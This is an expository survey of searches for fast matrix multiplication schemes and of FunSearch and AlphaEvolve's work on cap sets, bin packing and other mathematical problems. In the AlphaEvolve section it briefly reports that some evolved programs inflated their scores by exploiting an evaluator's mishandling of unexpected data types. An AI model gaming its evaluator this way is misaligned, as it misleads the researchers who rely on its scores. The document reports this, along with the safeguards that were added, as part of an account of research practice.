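No existing quantum computer can run the scientific programs. The fusion program needs about 10^11 T gates per run, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. Shirobokov and colleagues cite a projection of about a million operations for early error-corrected machines. The specifications also leave out the choice of error-correcting code, the layout of the qubits and the work of moving data between them.

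## Fast matrix multiplication schemes, 1969 to 2026

AlphaTensor-Quantum developed from a search for faster ways to multiply *matrices*, rectangular tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the running time of neural networks and scientific programs, and a computer can check a proposed method exactly in a fraction of a second.

Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry is

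c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21,

where a12 is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the standard method needs eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11             c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)             c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)             c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
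m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

Multiplying out the four products in c11 gives

```
 m1 =  a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22
 m4 =  a22·b21 - a22·b11
-m5 = -a11·b22 - a12·b22
 m7 =  a12·b21 + a12·b22 - a22·b21 - a22·b22
```

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a11·b11 + a12·b21, as required. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight multiplications were necessary. By 1971 other mathematicians had proved that six are not enough.

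### Why one multiplication matters

Strassen's formulas keep the A factor on the left and the B factor on the right, so they still work when the entries are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A program can split two 1,024×1,024 matrices into four blocks each, multiply them with seven block multiplications, and do each of those the same way. After ten rounds, it has used 7^10 (about 282 million) multiplications of numbers, compared with 8^10 (about 1.07 billion) for the standard method.

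In general, suppose a scheme multiplies n×n matrices with r products. Applied k times, it multiplies matrices of size N = n^k with

r^k = N^(log_n r)

products. The exponent is 3 for the standard method and log_2 7, about 2.807, for Strassen's. Additions affect the running time but not the exponent, because adding two N×N matrices takes only N² steps.

Two rounds of Strassen's scheme multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 products. A scheme with 48 lowers the exponent to 2.792, which saves 10% of the multiplications for N×N matrices when N is 1,024 and 19% when N is about a million. A 3×3 scheme would need at most 21 products to beat Strassen's exponent. The best one known, which Julian Laderman published in 1976, has 23.

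Theorists have proved that exponents below 2.372 are possible, but their methods are impractical. The searches described here look for small schemes that a program could use.

### The Brent equations

Every product in a scheme has three sets of coefficients. The set u gives the combination of entries from A, v gives the combination from B, and w gives the amount of the product that goes into each entry of the result. A scheme is correct if

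Σ u(a)·v(b)·w(c) = 1 when a·b belongs in c, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all the products, and there is one equation for every choice of an entry a of A, b of B and c of the result. These are the *Brent equations*. For example, a11·b22 does not belong in c11. In Strassen's scheme it occurs in m1, m3 and m5, whose coefficients in c11 are 1, 0 and −1. The sum is 1·1·1 + 1·(−1)·0 + 1·1·(−1) = 0, so this equation holds.

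The right-hand sides form a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, called the matrix multiplication *tensor*. Each product contributes a table with entries of the form u·v·w, called a *rank-one tensor*. A scheme is therefore a way to write the matrix multiplication tensor as a sum of rank-one tensors, and the tensor's *rank* is the smallest number of rank-one tensors in any such sum.

A scheme for multiplying n×n matrices must satisfy n^6 equations, which is 64 for 2×2, 729 for 3×3 and 15,625 for 5×5. A computer can check them in exact arithmetic, and a scheme that satisfies them all is correct for every pair of matrices. Solving the equations is far harder. A 3×3 scheme with 23 products has 621 coefficients, and even if each can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^296 combinations.

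### Least squares and SAT solvers

One search method, *alternating least squares*, starts with random decimal coefficients and reduces the total squared error in the equations. If u and v are fixed, the equations are linear in w, so a program can calculate the best w directly. It then fixes v and w, solves for u, and keeps cycling through the three.

The result is only approximate, so the program has to round the coefficients to exact values and check the equations again, and the rounded solution can fail that check. Sometimes the error approaches zero while the coefficients grow without limit, so the search does not converge to an exact scheme. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, used a numerical method that pushes the coefficients toward 0, ±1/2, ±1 and ±2 during the search. The method produced more than half of a collection of 62,029 essentially different 3×3 schemes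 with 23 products.

By 2013, Alexey Smirnov had used numerical searches to find a scheme that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 products instead of 54. Combining it with its two rotated versions gives a scheme that multiplies 54×54 matrices with 40³ products, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.774.

Marijn Heule, Manuel Kauers and Martina Seidl used *SAT solvers*, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They worked modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so multiplication is a logical "and" and addition is an "exclusive or". They found 17,376 different 3×3 schemes with 23 products, but none with 22. The first roughly 13,000 schemes took about 35 years of processor time.

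### AlphaTensor

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for schemes into a one-player game, which AlphaTensor-Quantum later adapted to circuits. Their system, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, starts with the matrix multiplication tensor. In each move, it chooses vectors u, v and w with entries from a small set of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2, and subtracts the resulting rank-one tensor from what remains. When only zeros are left, the moves form a correct scheme.

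AlphaTensor loses a point for each move, and if it reaches the move limit with nonzero entries left, it loses more points based on an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor. Most of the interesting games have more than 10^12 possible moves at each step. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the final score, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

The network learned from its own games and from artificial examples. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up random rank-one tensors produces a tensor whose decomposition is already known, so Fawzi and colleagues could make as many of these examples as they wanted. Training on both sources worked much better than on either alone. Training took a week on 64 of Google's AI chips, according to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023).

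AlphaTensor found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 products, down from the previous best of 49. This scheme works only in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor reduced the number of products from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76, but it did not beat 49 for 4×4 matrices.

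### Flip graphs

The 5×5 record lasted about a week before Kauers and Moosbauer broke it with random walks, a method they describe in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). The method starts with a correct scheme and makes small changes that keep it correct.

Write A⊗B⊗C for a product of the combinations A and B whose result goes to the outputs in C. If two products have the same A, a *flip* replaces them as follows:

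A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left-hand side plus A⊗B′⊗C minus A⊗B′⊗C, so the total is unchanged. For example, the standard 2×2 method adds a11·b11 to c11 and a11·b12 to c12. After a flip, the method adds a11·(b11 + b12) to c11, then adds a11·b12 to c12 and subtracts it from c11.

Flips keep the number of products the same, but they can lead to a scheme that computes the same product twice. A *reduction* then merges the two:

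A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′).

The *flip graph* has a point for each scheme, up to symmetry, and a line for each flip or reduction. Kauers and Moosbauer's program walks through it at random, taking a reduction whenever it finds one, and can make 100 million steps within minutes. For 3×3 matrices modulo 2, more than 95% of walks from the standard method reached 23 products within ten million steps, and none reached 22.

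For 5×5 matrices, random walks starting from the standard method got no lower than 97 products. When Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme instead, they reached 95 within seconds, so this improvement depended on AlphaTensor's work. For a 4×4 matrix times a 4×5 matrix, however, walks from the standard method found a scheme with 60 products modulo 2, fewer than the 63 in AlphaTensor's best scheme.

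Every point on a random walk is already a correct scheme, whereas AlphaTensor builds a whole scheme from nothing, and one bad move can ruin it. The walking program therefore does not have to check the Brent equations as it goes, much as Denali did not need to test code that it derived through correct rules. Working modulo 2 also helps the walks, because there are fewer possible factors, so two products are more likely to share one. Checking takes very little computation in both methods, so the difference came from how they generate candidates.

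A scheme modulo 2 can sometimes be turned into one for ordinary numbers. *Hensel lifting* adjusts the coefficients so that the equations hold modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, solving a set of linear equations each time. After enough steps, a program can often recover exact whole-number or fractional coefficients and check them. Kauers and Moosbauer used this method to obtain a 5×5 scheme with 97 products for ordinary numbers, one fewer than the previous record. But none of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 products for 4×4 matrices could be lifted even to modulo 4.

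### Better walks and faster machines

A walk can get stuck when no two products share a factor. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" move that splits one product into two, which creates a shared factor but adds a product. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole considered only schemes that stay the same when the three factors of every product rotate. This leaves out most schemes but makes the graph much smaller. In 2025 they reached 93 products for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. The 6×6 scheme gives an exponent slightly higher than Strassen's, and a scheme with 152 products would give a lower one.

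Kauers and Isaac Wood added moves between matrix sizes, so a search at one size can start from a good scheme for another. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, combined such moves with a way of building large schemes from small ones. This improved the records for 207 of the 680 formats with dimensions from 2 to 16, and brought the number of known schemes in that range with a lower exponent than Strassen's to 52.

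Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, rewrote the search to run on graphics chips. Their program makes over a billion steps a second, about 380 times as many as an earlier graphics-chip program on 7×7 matrices. It reduced the 7×7 record modulo 2 from 248 products to 245. That is a modest gain for such a large speedup, and some of it may be due to a new kind of flip that the paper also introduced.

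### AlphaEvolve's 48 products

In May 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) announced in *AlphaEvolve* a scheme that multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 products. AlphaEvolve's language models improved a numerical optimization program, which then found the scheme's coefficients. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the changes to the program took 15 mutations. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix formats, matching the record on 38 and improving it on 14.

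Complex coefficients are a drawback for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them with a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R,

(P·A·Q⁻¹)(Q·B·R⁻¹) = P·(A·B)·R⁻¹.

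Transforming the input matrices, applying a scheme to them, and then undoing the transformation's effect on the product gives another scheme with the same number of products but different coefficients. Dumas and colleagues found a transformation that turned all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients into rational numbers. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2.

Another reply concerned the history. The AlphaEvolve white paper described a 4×4 scheme with rank below 49 as a problem that had been open for 56 years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* objects that Shmuel Winograd's work from 1968 already gives a method with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

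x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2.

Each of the 16 output entries is a sum of four products. The identity replaces these with two, so the entries take 32 multiplications. The corrections x1·x2 depend only on the row of A, so the four rows need eight of them, and the four columns of B need another eight, bringing the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

However, the identity holds only if x2·y2 equals y2·x2, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices, so a program can't apply the method recursively to blocks. The white paper's statement is correct if "rank" has its technical meaning, because rank covers only schemes that keep the factors in order. But the claim that nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications is false. Dumas and colleagues also note that a similar 48-product result was announced before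 AlphaEvolve. The 48-product scheme did not set a record for the exponent either, because Smirnov's rectangular scheme already gave a lower one.

Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 products for complex numbers as an unsolved problem, and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. The lower bound in the problem library MIPLIB is only 34.

### The best known schemes in late 2026

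The table shows the fewest products known for some small formats. The figures for the two rectangular formats come from *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (March 2026). "Ordinary" means rational, real and complex numbers, and "all" also includes arithmetic modulo 2.

| Format | Standard method | Fewest known | Numbers | Found | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 by 2×2 | 8 | 7 | all | 1969 | 2.807 |
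| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | all | 1976 | 2.854 |
| 3×3 by 3×6 | 54 | 40 | ordinary | 2013 | 2.774 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 63 | ordinary | 2025 | 2.805 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 48 | ordinary | 2025 | 2.792 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 47 | modulo 2 | 2022 | 2.777 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | all | 2025 | 2.816 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 216 | 153 | all | 2025 | 2.808 |
| 7×7 by 7×7 | 343 | 245 | modulo 2 | 2026 | 2.827 |

Proving that no scheme with fewer products exists takes a separate argument. For 3×3 matrices modulo 2, the best lower bound was 19 at the start of 2026, and it rose four times that year. *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) presents one of the proofs that at least 21 products are necessary, developed by an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine.

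In October, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) showed that 22 products are not enough to multiply 3x3 matrices modulo 2. The nine entries of A have only 511 nonzero combinations modulo 2, and a scheme with 22 products would have to use 22 different ones. Tomar's program found about 75 million sets of 22 that satisfied a list of necessary conditions, counting sets related by symmetry as one. An exhaustive search showed that none of them could be completed to a scheme. The proof assistant Lean checked the result.

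This result explains why Kauers and Moosbauer's walks never reached 22. It also covers schemes with whole-number coefficients, because any such scheme still works modulo 2. It does not cover schemes with coefficients such as 1/2, which have no value modulo 2. For ordinary numbers, the minimum could still be 21, 22 or 23.

Tomar also rechecked a public collection of 64,159 schemes from Kauers and found errors in 1,920 of them, each of which could be corrected by changing one factor of one product. Because published files can contain such errors, users need to run an exact check on the file they plan to use.

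### Rank and running time

Two schemes with the same rank can need very different numbers of additions. Laderman's 3×3 scheme originally used 98, and researchers later rearranged it to use 62. Other schemes with 23 products need as few as 55, which is one reason to collect thousands of them.

For 4×4 matrices, the operation count that Dumas and colleagues give for their first version of the 48-product scheme implies 315 additions and multiplications by constants in each round. Two rounds of Winograd's version of Strassen's scheme need 165 additions. The 48-product scheme thus saves one block multiplication but adds 150 simpler block operations. Multiplying two M×M blocks by the standard method takes about 2M³ operations, and each simpler block operation takes M². The new scheme therefore uses fewer operations when M is more than about 75, or when the whole matrix is more than about 300 entries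 wide.

This count treats all operations as equally fast, but processors often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. A program uses each number only once when adding two blocks, but can use it M times after loading it when multiplying them. The extra additions therefore take up more of the running time than of the operation count, so the real break-even size is likely to be larger.

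Fast schemes can also magnify rounding errors. Suppose a11 and b12 are 1, a12 is 0 and b22 is 10^17. The standard method gives c12 = 1·1 + 0·10^17 = 1. Strassen's method first calculates b12 − b22, which rounds to −10^17 because a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits. Then m3 is −10^17 and m5 is 10^17, so their sum gives c12 = 0. Checking a scheme against the Brent equations does not detect this problem, because the equations assume exact arithmetic. Errors are usually much smaller than in this example, and they depend on the coefficients as well as the rank. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a 48-product scheme with smaller errors than earlier fast methods.

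In *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication*, Napoli (2026) designed a dedicated circuit for the 48-product scheme and compared it with one for the standard method. The 48-product circuit needed less hardware when inputs had more than about 40 bits, but the standard circuit was faster and used less power.

Fawzi and colleagues also had AlphaTensor optimize for measured running time instead of rank alone. The schemes it found for particular hardware multiplied large matrices faster on that hardware than human-designed algorithms did. But running time depends on the machine as well as the scheme, so the score no longer comes from an exact calculation.

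## FunSearch and programs written by language models, 2023

AlphaTensor and the flip-graph walks work directly on a multiplication scheme. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, instead searches for a short program that builds the mathematical object. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) argue that the objects people look for usually have structure, so a program can describe them much more briefly than a list can. One of their programs generates a set of 237,984 vectors in a few lines. Such programs also proved useful because people can read them.

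### Cap sets

A *cap set* is a collection of vectors of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct vectors add up to all zeros. The vectors are added digit by digit modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Three digits add up to 0 modulo 3 exactly when they are all the same or all different.

For n = 1, the three vectors 0, 1 and 2 add up to zero, so the largest cap set has two vectors. For n = 2, the nine vectors form a 3×3 grid. The vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set. Each position contains only 0s and 1s, so three of these vectors could add up to zero only if they were identical.

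Any five vectors in the grid include three that add up to zero. Three vectors that add up to zero form a *line*, and every row of the grid is a line, so five vectors that avoided this would have to be split among the rows as 2, 2 and 1. Let P be the vector that is alone in its row. Three other lines pass through P, and together they cover the other two rows. The remaining four vectors lie on those three lines, so two of them share a line with P, and these three vectors add up to zero.

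The vectors in $\mathbb{F}_3^n$ whose entries are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size $2^n$, but larger cap sets exist from n = 3 on. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) lists the best known sizes. Those up to dimension 6 are proven to be the largest possible.

| Dimension n | All vectors | Largest known cap set | nth root of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.000 |
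| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 2.080 |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | 2.115 |
| 5 | 243 | 45 | 2.141 |
| 6 | 729 | 112 | 2.196 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 236 | 2.183 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 512 | 2.181 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 1,104 | 2.178 |

The check is exact and quick. Any two vectors determine the third on their line, which is minus their sum. A set of 512 has 130,816 pairs, and a program only has to confirm that none of the third vectors is in the set. Finding such a set is harder, since there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 vectors in dimension 8.

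### One evolved function

A FunSearch user writes an evaluator and a *skeleton*, a program in which FunSearch evolves only one function. (DeepMind's later AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs.) For cap sets, that function gives every vector a priority. The skeleton goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that does not complete a line with two already in the set. Once it has added 00 and 01, for example, it rules out 02. The score is the size of the finished set. Even a useless priority function produces a valid cap set, so the search has no false accepts to exploit unless the skeleton has a bug.

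The first priority function returns 0 for every vector. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it selects exactly the vectors made of zeros and ones. There are 256 of these in dimension 8.

FunSearch gets a new function by showing a language model two earlier versions, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third for the model to complete. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, with no extra training for these problems. An evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or exceeds its time or memory limits. Otherwise, FunSearch adds it to the population.

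The population consists of ten *islands* that evolve separately. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical scores form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from cluster i is proportional to

exp(s_i / T),

where s_i is its score and T is at most 0.1. If the score is the size of a single set, one extra vector makes a cluster at least 22,000 times as likely. Each island therefore builds almost entirely on its best programs, and the variety has to come mostly from having several islands.

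Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast language model over a slower, better one and took on the order of a million samples from it. They allowed 30 seconds to evaluate each cap set program and up to 15 minutes for programs on the slowest of their other problems. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), a run of two million programs would take two days with 15 copies of StarCoder, a small open model, and 160 evaluators, and would cost $800 to $1,400. If all the machines were busy throughout, each program would take 1.3 seconds of GPU time to write and 14 seconds of CPU time to check.

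### The set of 512

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors. The previous record was 496, according to Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and at that rate 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success. If each run cost as much as the one estimated in the supplement, all 140 would have cost between $112,000 and $196,000.

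The researchers then worked out rules that describe the set. The skeleton had added vectors in order of priority, and the first 128 were half of the 256 vectors that contain no zeros. The priority function depended heavily on whether digits in mirrored positions were equal, which led the researchers to the rule that the digits must match in at least two of three mirrored pairs. Similar rules, with some extra conditions, described the other 384 vectors. The set resembled Hill's cap, the 112-vector set that is the largest possible in dimension 6.

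In November 2026 Holden made the connection between Hill's cap and FunSearch's set exact. His construction starts from a cap set of s vectors that stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign. If c of the vectors have zeros in both coordinates, it produces a cap set of 4(s + c) vectors in two more dimensions. Hill's cap gives a set of 4(112 + 16) = 512 vectors, still the record in dimension 8, which is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. The same construction turns the 236-vector set in dimension 7 into a set of 4(236 + 40) = 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082.

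### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension n. The *capacity* is the limit of the nth root of the maximum size as n increases. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so the nth root of any cap set's size is a lower bound on the capacity. The 512-vector set doesn't improve this bound, because its root, 2.181, is lower than the 2.196 of Hill's cap. The best bound before FunSearch, 2.2180, came from a better way of combining small cap sets.

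That method uses an *admissible set*, a list of instructions for combining cap sets. A small example is 022, 102 and 110. Take two cap sets A1 and A2 of the same dimension, neither containing the zero vector, such that no vector of A1 plus a vector of A2 is zero. Replace every 0 in the instructions with the zero vector, every 1 with any member of A1 and every 2 with any member of A2. Each instruction then produces a family of longer vectors, and the three families together form a cap set:

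- Three vectors from one family cannot form a line, because the family is itself a product of cap sets.
- If two vectors come from one family and the third from another, some position has zero in the first two and not in the third.
- If all three come from different families, the middle position adds a member of A2, zero and a member of A1, which cannot give zero.

In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) use longer lists of this form to prove that every cap set's growth rate can be beaten in some higher dimension. The gain is tiny and would have changed the record at the time in the 452nd decimal place.

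Larger admissible sets give better bounds. If each instruction has n digits, w of them nonzero, a *full-size* set has one instruction for every choice of the w nonzero positions. FunSearch found a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, with 792 instructions, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

The priority function for this set used a digit's position only through its remainder after division by 4, and each condition compared digits four or eight places apart. The 12 digits therefore fell into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within a group did not change the priority. The skeleton skips some vectors, which could have broken this symmetry in the finished set, but the researchers checked and found that the set was symmetric. Fewer than 1% of full-size sets for n = 12 and w = 7 have this symmetry. Three of five runs found a full-size set, and all three sets had it.

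The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. A group of three digits has seven usable patterns, up to rotation, so for n = 24 the program ranks at most 7^8 (5.8 million) combinations instead of 3^24 (282 billion). This search found the set of 237,984 instructions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Davis considers this exchange between program and mathematician the most interesting part of the project, and gives almost all the credit to Jordan Ellenberg, the co-author who noticed the symmetry.

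The best upper bound on the capacity is about 2.755, so FunSearch closed roughly 0.4% of the gap. *X-evolve* (2025) reused the symmetry to find a larger admissible set and reached 2.2203. The mathematician Eric Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026, and two months later *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved a bound of 2.2292. Lu's improvement over *X-evolve* is about four times as large as FunSearch's over its predecessor. Lu's proof starts from a family of 352 sets that Paul Erdős and four co-authors had constructed by 1997 and finishes with exact integer calculations by computer.

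### What the language model contributed

To see which parts of FunSearch mattered, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed them one at a time and searched for a full-size symmetric set of 3,003 instructions. The complete system found one in two of five runs. A version that showed the model one earlier program instead of two succeeded once. Versions without the skeleton, without evolution or with a single island never found one. Five runs are too few to show that two successes are meaningfully better than one, but the complete system also found larger sets on average.

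Random mutations like those in older genetic programming did much worse than the language model. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 instructions short. StarCoder also did not find the full set, but it found sets large enough to beat the old bound on the capacity. So the search needed a model that could write code, though it did not depend on a particular one.

The comparison with SAT solvers is less clear, partly because the two methods did not have equal computing budgets. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of a solver for at least 50 hours each. Without extra constraints, the solver found a full-size set for n = 9 but not for n = 10, while FunSearch reached n = 12. FunSearch reached n = 15 only after the researchers added the symmetry, and they did not report a solver run with the symmetry added.

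Davis objects that the publicity was out of proportion to the mathematics, and that the model showed little understanding because nobody told it what the problem was. The claim that nobody told it is slightly too strong, since the prompt included a one-line description that mentioned cap sets, though it left out the greedy algorithm and the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mostly agree with Davis about the model's role. They regard it as a source of varied programs that run and occasionally contain an interesting idea.

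Repeating the experiment with a newer model would not show how much the model contributes. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which presents a new implementation of FunSearch, warns that later models may have seen the record-breaking program in their training data. New problems avoid this difficulty. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes using a cheap model from the French company Mistral to search for pairs of permutations. Programs evolved for one size of a problem tended not to do well at other sizes, which limits the advantage of having a program instead of a list.

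### Online bin packing

In *online bin packing*, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. *First fit* puts each item into the first bin with enough room, and *best fit* puts it into the bin with the least room that can still hold it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

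The best evolved rule for one group of benchmarks gives a bin a score of 1 to 4 if the item would leave at most seven units free. Otherwise the score is between 0.9 and 0.99 and rises with the space left over. Suppose an item of 40 units arrives and two bins have 48 and 70 units free. Best fit chooses the first and leaves an eight-unit gap that may never be filled. The evolved rule scores the bins 0.9 and 0.99 and chooses the second. If the first bin had 42 units free, it would score 4 and get the item.

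The researchers tested the rules on four standard collections, OR1 to OR4, and on items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which is similar to the distributions in many real scheduling jobs. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins each rule used exceeded a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
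|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved the OR rule on instances the size of those in OR1, which have the fewest items, but the rule's lead grew on the collections with more items. For the Weibull items, all ten runs produced a rule that beat both standard methods.

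The bin counts are still weaker evidence than a cap set. Anyone can check the 512 vectors, and the bound they prove holds permanently. The bin counts are also exact, but only for the instances tested, and a good average on those doesn't rule out bad results on others. For example, suppose bins hold 100 units, every item is 45 units, and the OR rule may choose empty bins. Putting a second item in the first bin would leave 10 units and score 0.95, while putting it in an empty bin would leave 55 units and score 0.99. The rule therefore gives every item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as first fit or best fit.

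This problem has occurred in later searches. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used hidden tests to rescore programs that four newer systems had evolved for programming contests. For two of the systems, the gains on the public tests did not carry over to the hidden tests on at least 30% of the problems.

Davis could not establish whether first fit and best fit were still the best methods to compare with. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite an older evolved rule that beat best fit by remembering earlier items, but their results do not include it. The choice of comparison hardly matters for the largest Weibull instances, because no method could save more than about 0.03% of the bins. It matters more for the OR collections, where FunSearch's rule is still 2.5% to 5.3% above the lower bound. Bin packing also has no single record to show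 how the rules rank in 2026, since a different distribution of items can reverse the ranking.

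## AlphaEvolve and open reimplementations on mathematical problems, 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop of rewriting and scoring programs but changes almost everything around it. The table follows a comparison in the 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
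| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or AI chips |
| Model calls | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, advice and detailed feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

Long evaluations are practical when a search needs fewer of them. On 100 machines, a million one-hour evaluations would take about 14 months, but 5,000 would take about two days.

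The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that it cannot change. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, often had to revise the problem as they went. In earlier trials inside Google, some programs had raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. Because of this, and because a full experiment could take several days, the mathematicians' version included a short test run and a second model that looked for known loopholes.

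### Search mode and generalizer mode

In *search mode*, each evolved program is itself a search method, so one slow model call produces a program that runs millions of fast checks. The program has a fixed time to improve the best object found so far, and it is scored on the best object it finds.

Early in a run, the best programs make large changes to a poor object, while later the best ones make small adjustments to a good one. The whole chain of programs produces the final object, so the last program may not be able to rebuild it from scratch, and reading that program may explain little about how the object was found.

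In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve instead looks for a rule, in the form of a program that must build an object for any size n. The program is scored on many sizes, so memorizing one good answer doesn't help. Georgiev and colleagues got better rules when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n.

Mathematicians can also discover something they weren't looking for by reading a program that AlphaEvolve wrote. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a search for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of how complicated the set of permutations between them is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of Python. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of permuted items was a power of 2. He and his colleagues worked out from the short version that the permutations in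 between formed a high-dimensional cube.

### The 67 problems

In the first half of 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on a new problem every day or two. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23 of the 67 problems, matched the best known result on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the problems already had proven optimal answers, which AlphaEvolve could at best match.

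Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The four got each result in a day or two, often outside their own fields. Tao warned that AI's successes in mathematics are scattered among many unreported failures. The study is better evidence than most because it covers every problem the team tried, including those it tried only briefly. Still, the team mostly chose problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible score, so the counts are weak evidence about other kinds of mathematics.

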